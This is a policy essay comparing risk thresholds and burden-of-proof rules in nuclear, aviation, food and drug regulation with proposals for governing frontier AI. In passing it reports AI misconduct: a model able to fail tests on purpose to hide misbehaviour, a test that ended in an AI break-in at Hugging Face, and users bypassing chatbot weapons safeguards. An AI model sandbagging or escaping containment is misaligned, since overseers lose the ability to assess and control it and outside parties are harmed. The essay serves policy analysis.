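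Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. The commission then turned these goals into numbers. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

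If a person's ordinary chance of dying in an accident were 1 in 2,000 a year, the plant could add no more than 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2 million. Many in the industry had wanted a limit of 1%. The NRC chose the lower figure so that people living near a reactor would have no special cause for concern, but it said a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers can't easily check a reactor against a death rate, because deaths depend on the wind, the evacuation and how many people live nearby. The NRC therefore also uses a benchmark for the reactor itself, under which the chance of severe core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. With 100 reactors at exactly that level, there would be one such accident a century on average. A capability threshold could play roughly the same role for AI as core damage does for reactors, because both are easier to measure than the harm they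 can lead to.

The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should be less likely than 1 in a million a year, but it did not define a large release. The staff worked on a definition for several years and gave up in 1993, having found that any definition they chose would make the guideline far stricter than the limits on deaths it was supposed to represent. Anyone who wants to limit the probability of an AI "catastrophe" could have the same problem, because the limit means little until someone defines which events count.

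In 1990, the NRC decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for its numerical safety goals to serve as "licensing standards or requirements", although writers on AI sometimes describe the goals as limits that each reactor must meet. A plant gets its licence by following detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to help judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors in general.

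### Aircraft

The limit for airliners looks by far the strictest. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this by test-flying a single aircraft.

*AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance for aircraft designers, explains the origin of the limit of one in a billion per hour of flight. The accident record implied roughly one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and it seemed reasonable to ask that new designs do no worse. But nobody could check a design against that total until they had analysed every system together. The guidance therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible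 system failures that could cause a serious accident. Dividing the total equally among them gives each one a limit of one in a billion, as the International Federation of Airworthiness also explains.

The most impressive number in safety engineering is a historical accident rate divided by a convenient round figure, but it is still useful. An engineer responsible for the rudder needs to know how reliable it must be before colleagues finish analysing the engines. Dividing by a round figure gives every team a target, and these targets should add up to an acceptable total risk.

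Aviation regulators don't rely on the numerical limit alone. In the United States, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. The aircraft has to survive the loss of any one part, however reliable the manufacturer believes that part to be. This protects passengers if the probability estimate is wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing systems across large aircraft, including their flight controls and engines.

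AI regulators would also have to divide their limits among developers. If society will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an AI-assisted epidemic, and ten developers each create that much risk, the total is close to 1 in 100. Regulators would have to specify whether a limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

### Using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability

Because the risks are hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, much as the NRC uses its safety goals to judge its regulations. They would also let companies compare a model's estimated risk directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeded the risk threshold, a company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

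The calculation is easiest to follow with numbers. Those below are invented.

Suppose 20 groups a year make a serious attempt to cause an epidemic, and a new model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. The model would add 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 epidemics a year, or one a century. If society allows a model to add only 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years, this model is ten times over the limit. To meet the limit, a model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

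The developer can't test for that directly, because it can't have people try to start epidemics, so it has to work out which steps the model would help with. Suppose the hardest part of the attack is a laboratory procedure that 2% of groups would complete without AI, and a group that completes it has a 5% chance of succeeding at everything else. The overall chance of success is then 0.1% (5% of 2%). If the model helps only with the procedure, it can raise the completion rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 2% to 2.1%, because that raises the overall chance of success by the permitted 0.005 points (5% of 0.1 points). The new model raises the completion rate to 3%, an increase of 1 point, which is ten times the limit.

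In principle, that gives a capability threshold, which a model crosses if the success rate on a harmless version of the procedure is more than 0.1 percentage points higher among people using the model than among people without it. But a trial would need about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting even a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 people in each group.

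The developer therefore needs a cheaper substitute test. It might ask specialists to write 100 troubleshooting problems based on what usually goes wrong in the procedure. Suppose they judge that a model that solves fewer than 30 would give a novice almost no help. The developer could set its capability threshold at 20 to leave a margin for error. Before release, any model that solved 20 or more would need either safeguards or a better study showing that it was less dangerous than its score suggested.

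The threshold of 20 depends heavily on the specialists' judgement, as a threshold in a company's existing framework would. But here a critic can follow the reasoning from 0.001 epidemics a year to 20 troubleshooting problems and say which step is wrong.

The critic might well start with the number of attempts. Nobody counts them reliably, and an error of a factor of ten changes the decision:

| Serious attempts a year | Epidemics the model would add each year | Permitted rise in each group's chance of success | Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove |
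|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 points | None |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.005 points | 90% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.0005 points | 99% |

The developer could release the model without safeguards if there were two attempts a year, but would need safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk if there were 200. The model and everything the developer could learn by testing it are the same in every row. A tenfold error in the model's effect on each group's chances would change the added risk as much as a tenfold error in the number of attempts. If both inputs were ten times too low, the true added risk would be a hundred times the estimate.

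Koessler and colleagues point out that companies and governments each hold part of the information needed to estimate risk. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attempt an attack. A developer working alone would have to guess at that threat, which is a practical reason for governments to help calculate the risk as well as set the limit.

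Companies could also deliberately underestimate risk. A developer that can no longer argue about what level of risk is acceptable has more reason to produce a low estimate, and the inputs are so uncertain that it could do so without telling an obvious lie. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

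### Proposals since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on defining such thresholds too. The promise let the companies base their thresholds on model capabilities instead of probabilities, and they have largely done so.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. It finds that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the definition. In AI, developers largely do both. The report proposes moving AI towards the arrangement used in those industries before a disaster forces governments to act, as happened with American dams.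 Federal dam safety legislation passed in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

The comparison is useful for showing who sets the limits, but it makes the limits look more uniform than they are. Behrens and Özcan treat the NRC's benchmark for core damage as something operators must demonstrate they meet, which is stricter than the NRC's own account. They also report that France's figure is ten times lower than the American one, and that Britain relies more on asking each operator to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues found that limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary much more widely, from a probability of 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A government copying other industries could justify almost any number in that range.

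In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, call for thresholds for a wider set of harms. Their first draft dealt with malicious uses of powerful capabilities. After a workshop and comments from outside experts, they added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They worry that focusing narrowly on catastrophes lets the industry avoid responsibility for damage that AI is more likely to do.

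Numerical limits are poorly suited to some harms from AI. People can tell whether an epidemic has happened and count the dead. But the Berkeley definition of intolerable risk also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and it is hard to imagine what a 1 in 10,000 chance of that would mean, or how anyone would know afterwards whether it had happened. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easier to measure, such as deaths, while working on ways to measure the others.

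Raman and colleagues also doubt that estimates of rare disasters are precise enough to set a numerical limit, since the calculation may produce only a very broad range of plausible answers. They still want companies to estimate likelihood and severity, but to combine the estimates with qualitative judgement and build in margins of safety. They want developers to compare each model with an appropriate base case and distinguish a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and leave governments and developers to set the red lines.

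If the estimate of 20 attempts in the invented example might be ten times too low, a cautious regulator could add a margin of safety by planning for 200. But the developer would then need safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk instead of 90%, and if 20 was right, the public might lose a useful model for little gain.

### How far the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds

Aviation's limit came from counting accidents, but frontier AI has no comparable record. It has had incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but no epidemic or loss of control on the scale these limits are meant to prevent. Even if it had, that record might be a poor guide to the next model's risk, because a new model can have abilities the last one lacked, whereas a new airliner is usually much like the old one.

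Aircraft and reactors also have fixed uses. An aircraft carries people and cargo between airports, so engineers can list the failures that would make it crash. A general-purpose model might draft a contract or control a laboratory robot, and its developer can't list everything customers will do with it. HSE is cautious about applying a limit set for one hazard to another, even when both are physical. It developed the 50-death limit for major industrial sites and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

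Limits on the risk to each individual transfer especially badly to AI. They work for a chemical plant because only a few thousand people live close to it, but a widely available AI model could affect almost anyone. If a model gave each of the world's eight billion people a 1 in a million chance of death every year, it would kill 8,000 people a year on average, even though each person's risk would still be at the edge of HSE's "broadly acceptable" band. Limits for AI would have to cover total harm or the worst single event.

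Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can apply a limit only to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which there is no downstream company to hold responsible. This answers much of the objection about open-ended uses, because it is possible to study how a model might help someone make a virus without predicting every use of the model.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a trial of its safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low, but set no numerical limit. Many of the dangers that worry AI developers, such as terrorism and criminal hacking, are also deliberate attacks. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical limits for accidents and something closer to mandatory precautions for misuse.

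Supporters of limits can reply that nuclear regulators also proposed numbers without waiting for experience. Farmer published his proposal in 1967, and the American staff suggested 1 in a million in 1973, two years before the first study that could estimate a reactor's overall risk. When the advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it acknowledged that engineers would often have to rely mainly on judgement, but it thought numbers would give them a standard to judge against.

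The reply is right about the proposals, but the NRC did not adopt its goals until 1986, and by then it had a method for calculating risk. Meltdowns were too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency directly, but they could calculate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that break fairly often. The results were still unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner, one of which was first estimated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other. After recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two. AI developers can measure some failure rates, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but they have no established way to combine them into the probability of a disaster.

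The history shows that a regulator can usefully set a numerical limit on risk before it can measure compliance precisely, as long as it doesn't rely too heavily on the number. British inspectors rely mainly on good practice, American nuclear regulators on detailed regulations, and aircraft designers on the rule that no single fault may be catastrophic. In each case, the limit helps people judge whether those other rules are strict enough. A government that set a limit for AI without any such rules would be copying the part of the system that is used least from day to day.

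Suppose a regulator had allowed GPT-6 Astra to add no more than one billion-dollar cyberattack every 1,000 years, on average. OpenAI would have had to publish, or at least show the regulator, how many criminals it expected to try using Astra for such attacks, how much Astra would help them and how much of that help its safeguards would block. Outsiders would have learned much more about why the company thought the risk was low enough.

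They might still not have known whether Astra met the limit. If honest estimates had run from 0.0001 to 0.01 attacks a year, the limit would have fallen in the middle, and whether OpenAI could release the model would have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

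## The view that developers must prove their systems do no harm

If OpenAI had carried the burden of proof in that example, it would have had to hold GPT-6 Astra back, because estimates that fall on both sides of a limit don't prove that the risk is below it. Some campaigners think AI companies should always carry that burden.

In the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), the campaign group Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the privacy organisation EPIC write that at each phase of a system's life, "the burden should be on companies to prove their systems are not harmful". "Zero trust" comes from computer security, where it describes a network that checks every user and device instead of assuming that those already inside are safe. The three groups want governments to treat AI companies the same way.

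Amba Kak is connected with this demand through AI Now, which she co-directs, but her own comments in August 2026 were broader. Meta had just agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle accusations by prosecutors from 47 states that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. According to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak said that society cannot rely on fines or litigation "after harms have already transpired", and called for "rules of the road". Her call to act before harm occurs leaves open who must prove what, because a rule can still require the authorities to prove a violation, as police must when they enforce a speed limit.

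At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Kak also praised commitments to test AI systems before release, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argued that weak regulation is as bad as none. It is safest to credit Kak with wanting early testing and strong rules, and to credit AI Now and its partners with the view that developers bear the burden of proof.

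### Why the burden might belong with companies

Suppose an AI model helps plan an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win an ordinary negligence claim, the family would have to show what the developer did wrong, perhaps that it ignored a worrying test. But the developer holds the records that might prove it. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) calls this "an impossible burden". The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the damage even if they had not been careless. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives.

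Strict liability would spare the family from proving fault, but it would still apply only after the patient had died. After the worst disasters, the developer may be unable to pay. At the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause a £1 trillion loss. A developer that would go bankrupt at a small fraction of that sum has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

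The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test its model. If a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can avoid producing evidence against itself by skipping a test, whereas a missing test counts against a developer that has to show its model is safe.

Knowing the most about a risk is a reason for a developer to have to explain it, and doesn't by itself give the developer the right to impose it on other people. Developers say they should decide whether to release their systems because they know them best. This is the best argument for letting them judge their own systems, and OpenAI's simulation of its staff's Codex tasks supports it. But if only OpenAI can run such a test, it makes sense to require OpenAI to run it and show others the results.

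Another argument for this view concerns who is harmed by a mistake. In Accountable Tech's announcement of the framework, Sarah Myers West of AI Now said that companies were pushing AI systems into wide use before they were ready, "and the public bears the burden". A company that wrongly holds back a safe model loses sales, but if it wrongly releases a dangerous one, much of the harm may fall on people who never used it. Customers also lose something when a safe model is held back, and how much that should count is a separate argument about the benefits of release.

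The framework would also apply earlier than most release rules, because it covers a system "at each phase" of its life. OpenAI would have had to show, before the July 2026 test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, that its test environment could contain the model.

### Which harms count

Developers' frameworks concentrate on severe dangers such as weapons and loss of control. AI Now and its partners instead list scams, election manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy as near-term harms, and environmental damage, job disruption and the growing power of large technology companies as longer-term threats. Kak wants people to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives", according to the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*.

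This emphasis has a strategic reason. In an article the AI Now Institute lists as *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Myers West said after a 2023 US Senate hearing that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about systems smarter than humans. Companies never have to answer for the systems they are selling if the discussion of danger is always about future ones.

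AI Now still holds this view. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in the words of the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Many people who work on AI risk would dispute the word "unsubstantiated". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the danger of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing development. Those who disagree with Khlaaf can also point out that a court can compensate someone a hiring tool unfairly rejected, but a loss of control may be impossible to reverse.

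The incidents of 2026 make the two sides look closer together. The break-in at Hugging Face had an actual victim, so it counts as a present harm, but it is also the sort of event that worries people concerned about loss of control. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at AI Now, attributed rogue behaviour by AI systems partly to companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Someone who accepts that explanation can want a company to prove that its test environment is secure without taking a position on extinction. AI Now has also addressed weapons. When NBC News found in October 2025 that users could bypass ChatGPT's safeguards and get weapons instructions, Myers West called for robust testing before release, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI on the battlefield* page.

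A longer list of harms gives developers more to prove, but some of the added harms are easier to test for than the catastrophes because the tests don't require guessing how many terrorists there are. To check a hiring tool for discrimination, a developer can submit thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for details suggesting the applicant's race or sex. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of one group and 21% of the other. The second rate is 70% of the first. Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80% was a warning sign.

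Harm to children is harder to rule out, because a chatbot that seems harmless in a one-hour test may still make a child dependent on it over six months. A company could run a limited trial with volunteers and their parents, but the trial would take time and would probably miss rare harms.

Testing a single product would not help with some of the harms on AI Now's list. An accounting system may put accountants out of work precisely because it works well, and a company cannot show by testing a model that the AI industry will not become too powerful. The framework mostly deals with such problems in other ways. It would bar the dominant cloud-computing companies from owning large commercial AI products and restrict the use of personal data. It would also ban certain practices outright, including predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing, which removes the need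 to decide whether they have been proved safe.

The burden of proof fits harms that a developer can foresee, test for and reduce, such as discrimination by a hiring tool or help with a cyberattack. It doesn't have to cover every harm that AI Now cares about. Even for the harms it fits, "not harmful" could mean any of three things, all of which American law has tried: that the system will never hurt anyone, that informed people can be reasonably certain it won't, or that the risk is below a stated limit.

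### Zero harm and the Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that new food additives were safe before selling them. One sentence in the law, known as the Delaney Clause after the New York congressman James Delaney, barred regulators from considering an additive safe if appropriate tests found that it caused cancer in people or animals. It made no exception for small doses or risks. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

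In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, gave a user at most a 1 in 19 billion chance of cancer over a lifetime. At that risk, the dye would be expected to cause less than half a case if all eight billion people alive used it. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court read the law literally and ruled that the FDA had to ban the dye anyway.

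A rule against any risk also becomes stricter as science improves, because chemists can detect smaller traces and more tests can reveal a tumour. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. The public objected, and Congress suspended the ban within months. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a mechanism that does not occur in people. The clause is still law for additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the dye does not affect people in the same way.

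The clause could even leave people less safe. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that the clause kept new pesticides off the market while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. A similar rule for AI could have the same effect. If it had blocked GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI could not prove the model harmless, but left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, customers would have been kept on the model that did worse in OpenAI's test for unauthorised actions. To avoid this, a government would also have to apply the rule to models already on sale.

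The Delaney Clause, though strict, banned an additive only after someone had found that it caused cancer. It did not require companies to prove that an additive could not cause cancer. Requiring developers to prove that an AI system does no harm would be much stricter.

A closer equivalent for AI would be a ban on any model that tests show to have a specific, very dangerous ability. Such a ban for hacking would have stopped Astra's release, whatever safeguards OpenAI had added. One could defend a ban for an ability so dangerous that no safeguard seems good enough, but it would be unworkable as a rule for every harm an AI system might do.

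### Reasonable certainty

In 1992 another appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had to apply the Delaney Clause to pesticide residues in processed food, however small the risk. The ruling would have forced many common pesticides off the market. Four years later, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required the agency to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure.

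The new standard allows a small amount of risk, though it sounds nearly as absolute as the old one. A committee of the House of Representatives said it expected regulators to accept a negligible risk of cancer, which in practice meant about one extra case per million people exposed over a lifetime.

For other kinds of damage, regulators build in margins of safety. Suppose animals show no ill effects from a pesticide at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators usually divide by ten, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again, because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 law added another factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data support a different margin. With all three factors, the limit is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day.

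AI developers can't copy this calculation directly. A thousandth of a pesticide dose usually does far less damage, but giving a model to a thousandth as many people may not make it a thousand times safer, since one skilled criminal among them could be enough to cause the harm. The law's rule on total exposure would be easier to apply to AI. Regulators have to add up a person's exposure to residues from all food and drinking water, so a manufacturer cannot defend its product by saying that it adds only a little to the rest. An AI regulator that added up the risk from all available models would avoid the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

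Reasonable certainty is also closer than zero harm to what AI Now and its partners, including Accountable Tech, seem to want. Their slogan is absolute, but they would have companies document "reasonably foreseeable harms" and propose ways to reduce them "where that is possible", a qualification they would not need if they expected zero harm. They also write that serious harms must be "provably accounted for" before deployment, which a company could do while admitting that some risk remains.

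Under this standard, OpenAI might have justified giving Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of vetted testers well before it could justify wider access. Without a figure for how well all its safeguards worked together, the company would have found it harder to show with reasonable certainty that giving millions of customers access would do no harm. But people can still disagree about what counts as "reasonable", and the pesticide standard became workable only when regulators said how small a risk they would ignore.

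### Proof that the risk is below a limit

*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes that a regulator first set thresholds for major risks. A company that wants to develop or deploy a high-risk AI system would then have to present evidence that it will keep those risks below the thresholds. This combines the numerical limits that other industries use with a burden of proof on the developer.

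In the invented Astra example, the highest honest estimate of the risk was ten times the limit. Under this view, OpenAI could not release the model by pointing to the lower estimates. It would have to bring the highest one below the limit, either with better evidence or with safeguards that removed at least another 90% of the risk. The regulator would still have to choose a standard of proof. If OpenAI needed to be 90% sure of meeting the limit, it could disregard the most pessimistic tenth of the possibilities, but only the most pessimistic hundredth if it needed to be 99% sure.

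Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about what the model does in tests, what happens inside it, and how the company trained it. They also want evidence about the company itself, such as its security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

Using several kinds of evidence matters because one kind can undermine another. Astra did well in OpenAI's tests of behaviour, but it could fail tests on purpose without being caught. A model with that ability could, in principle, hide a tendency to misbehave, so its good results are weaker evidence than the same results from a model without it. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI would have had to make up for this with other evidence.

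### When the regulator has to prove the danger

Opponents of a "no harm" rule can cite a 1980 US Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. He considered a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes.

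The decision is a good argument against requiring proof of zero harm, but not against making companies supply the proof, because it shows what can happen when they don't have to. Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not before it could tighten the limit. OSHA took until 1987 to collect the evidence and restore the limit of 1 part per million, and until then employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much. Justice Thurgood Marshall had objected in his dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

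The ruling also does not stop Congress from placing the burden of proof on AI developers. The court was interpreting one law about workplaces, and the laws on food additives and drugs already require companies to show that their products are safe before selling them.

### Drug approval

AI Now and its partners compare AI with drugs. They describe how drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on research and test compounds on animals, then on people in three phases of trials, before asking the FDA for approval. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The groups say they are not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", and that rules for AI would have to be faster and more flexible.

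Thalidomide shows how requiring a company to prove its product safe can prevent harm. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not know that it caused birth defects, but she could withhold approval without proving that it was dangerous. She kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the application was still pending when doctors abroad discovered that the drug had severely harmed thousands of babies.

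At the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval and show that a drug is effective as well as safe. Carpenter, a scholar of the FDA, says in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast that the government also specifies many of the tests much more strictly than in other industries. AI Now and its partners want a similar effectiveness requirement for AI, because companies often exaggerate what their systems can do.

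Thalidomide also shows that "not harmful" misdescribes the drug standard. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was as dangerous to an unborn child as it had been in 1960, but the company could now show that it helped particular patients and that the controls would limit the harm. The framework acknowledges that drug companies must show that benefits outweigh risks. Under the same model, an AI developer would not have to prove its system harmless, and could argue that its benefits justify some harm.

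That argument applies less well to AI than to drugs. A leprosy patient who takes thalidomide gets the benefit and most of the risk, and can refuse the drug. When a hacking model helps a programmer in one city and a criminal in another, the criminal's victims had no chance to refuse the risk.

### Proving a negative

Critics of the rule are right that no amount of testing can prove that a model will never do harm. Even a long run of clean test results may rule out little. But the FDA acknowledges in its food additive rules that nobody can establish complete harmlessness, and companies have been getting additives approved for decades. The objection therefore defeats the demand for zero harm but not the other standards.

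A more serious problem is that developers may not yet be able to meet even a moderate standard. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that others could check.

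If Cotra is right, a strict burden of proof for loss of control would in effect pause releases of the most capable models until the science improved. Some supporters would welcome that. They can argue that a drug company with inconclusive trials can't sell its drug just because good trials are difficult, and that developers would spend far more on measuring risk if their sales depended on it. Both points are fair, but anyone who proposes the rule should say plainly that it might stop releases for years, and not present it as a routine documentation requirement.

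### General-purpose systems

A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, but a chatbot is not limited to one use. With enough users, even a very safe chatbot will hurt somebody, so a literal requirement to prove that a system is not harmful would ban every widely used general-purpose system.

AI Now and its partners partly answer this by asking for different tests for different systems, such as a tool that detects disease, one that screens job applicants and a general-purpose language model. A developer could also seek approval for one use at a time, for instance office work before medical advice. But the developer can't easily stop customers from asking an office assistant about chest pains. Doctors also often prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but they have medical training that most customers lack.

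Misuse further weakens the comparison with drugs. According to the framework, drug companies are not liable for harm caused by patients who misuse their products. Criminal misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI, so a rule that excluded it would leave out much of the risk. Yet Project DisCo, a technology industry policy site, objects to making developers responsible for it. It criticised a version of New York's RAISE Act that prohibited a release if safeguards could not prevent "unreasonable" risks. It argued that developers can't assess speculative uses by other people and that the bill did not define an appropriate safeguard.

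The first complaint goes too far, because developers can study misuse without imagining every possible user. OpenAI tested how often Astra refused prompts designed to get help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has written detailed scenarios about who might use its models to make weapons. The complaint about undefined safeguards is stronger. A developer that must prove something needs to know what would count as proof, and "unreasonable risk" is no clearer than OpenAI's own phrase "sufficiently minimized".

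### The advantage for large firms

Proving that a system does no harm costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. If a thorough safety study costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but makes a $5 million model five times as expensive. A rule that campaigners wrote to restrain the largest AI companies might therefore protect them from competition.

When Kak praised the testing commitments at Bletchley Park, she also raised a related worry about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". The framework addresses this by combining the burden of proof with limits on the power of large companies, and by fitting each company's duties to its place in the supply chain. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model could rely on the developer's evidence about weapons and hacking, and would have to show only that its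 own app was suitable for children.

Putting the burden of proof on developers might even help small firms. The Future of Life Institute says that large developers use contracts to pass responsibility down to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The burden of proof would return that responsibility to the large developers. It would do less for a start-up that wanted to train its own frontier model. A regulator could ask for less evidence for less capable models, but it would be hard to justify a lower standard for a dangerous model because a small company made it.

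### Approval as a formality

Sarah Myers West has doubts about licensing AI companies as a way to carry out her institute's demand. When witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearing proposed licences, she warned of a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies get their licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when something goes wrong.

American law on medical devices gives her some support. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a catheter that had burst inside him, because the FDA had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label, although the FDA had approved the label. The laws for devices and drugs differ, and lawmakers would have to choose which approach an AI law followed. If approval protects a developer from lawsuits,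 a weak approval process could leave victims worse off than having no approval process.

Companies can also choose which evidence to show. In 2008, Turner and colleagues published a comparison of the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% appeared positive in the journals, because most of the disappointing trials were either unpublished or presented as successes. The FDA saw the disappointing results because companies had to give it all their results. A developer that must prove its model safe should likewise have to register its tests in advance and hand over the failures.

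These details are worth getting right at the start. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts from eight regulated fields said early choices about testing rules are hard to undo. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in light rules, but the Delaney Clause supports the experts' point, since Congress took 38 years to change one sentence for pesticides.

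OpenAI's November policy already puts part of the burden of proof on the company, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that burden, whereas a drug company has to persuade the FDA.

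## The view that an outside body should approve each release

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because she judged the company's evidence too weak. She had no numerical limit on how dangerous a sedative could be. Supporters of outside approval want an independent body to have similar authority over frontier AI, so that a developer could not release a new model until that body had examined the evidence and agreed.

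Independent judgement is most useful when the evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and no formula combines those two findings into one number. Someone who has read all the evidence can still reach a sensible decision and attach conditions to it, such as limiting the model to customers who accept extra monitoring. OpenAI's leaders made such a judgement in September, but they stood to earn a great deal from the model.

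An outside body could also compare Astra with rival models, add up the risk from all of them, and use government intelligence that no developer has.

Decisions made without a numerical limit need not be arbitrary, because each can guide the next. British employers, for instance, have been able to learn from court rulings on "gross disproportion" since 1949. If an AI regulator published its reasons for approving Astra, the public and the developer of the next hard-to-monitor model would know roughly what to expect.

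According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them. All three also proposed bodies that could limit access to models they considered too dangerous.

### Amodei and the comparison with aircraft

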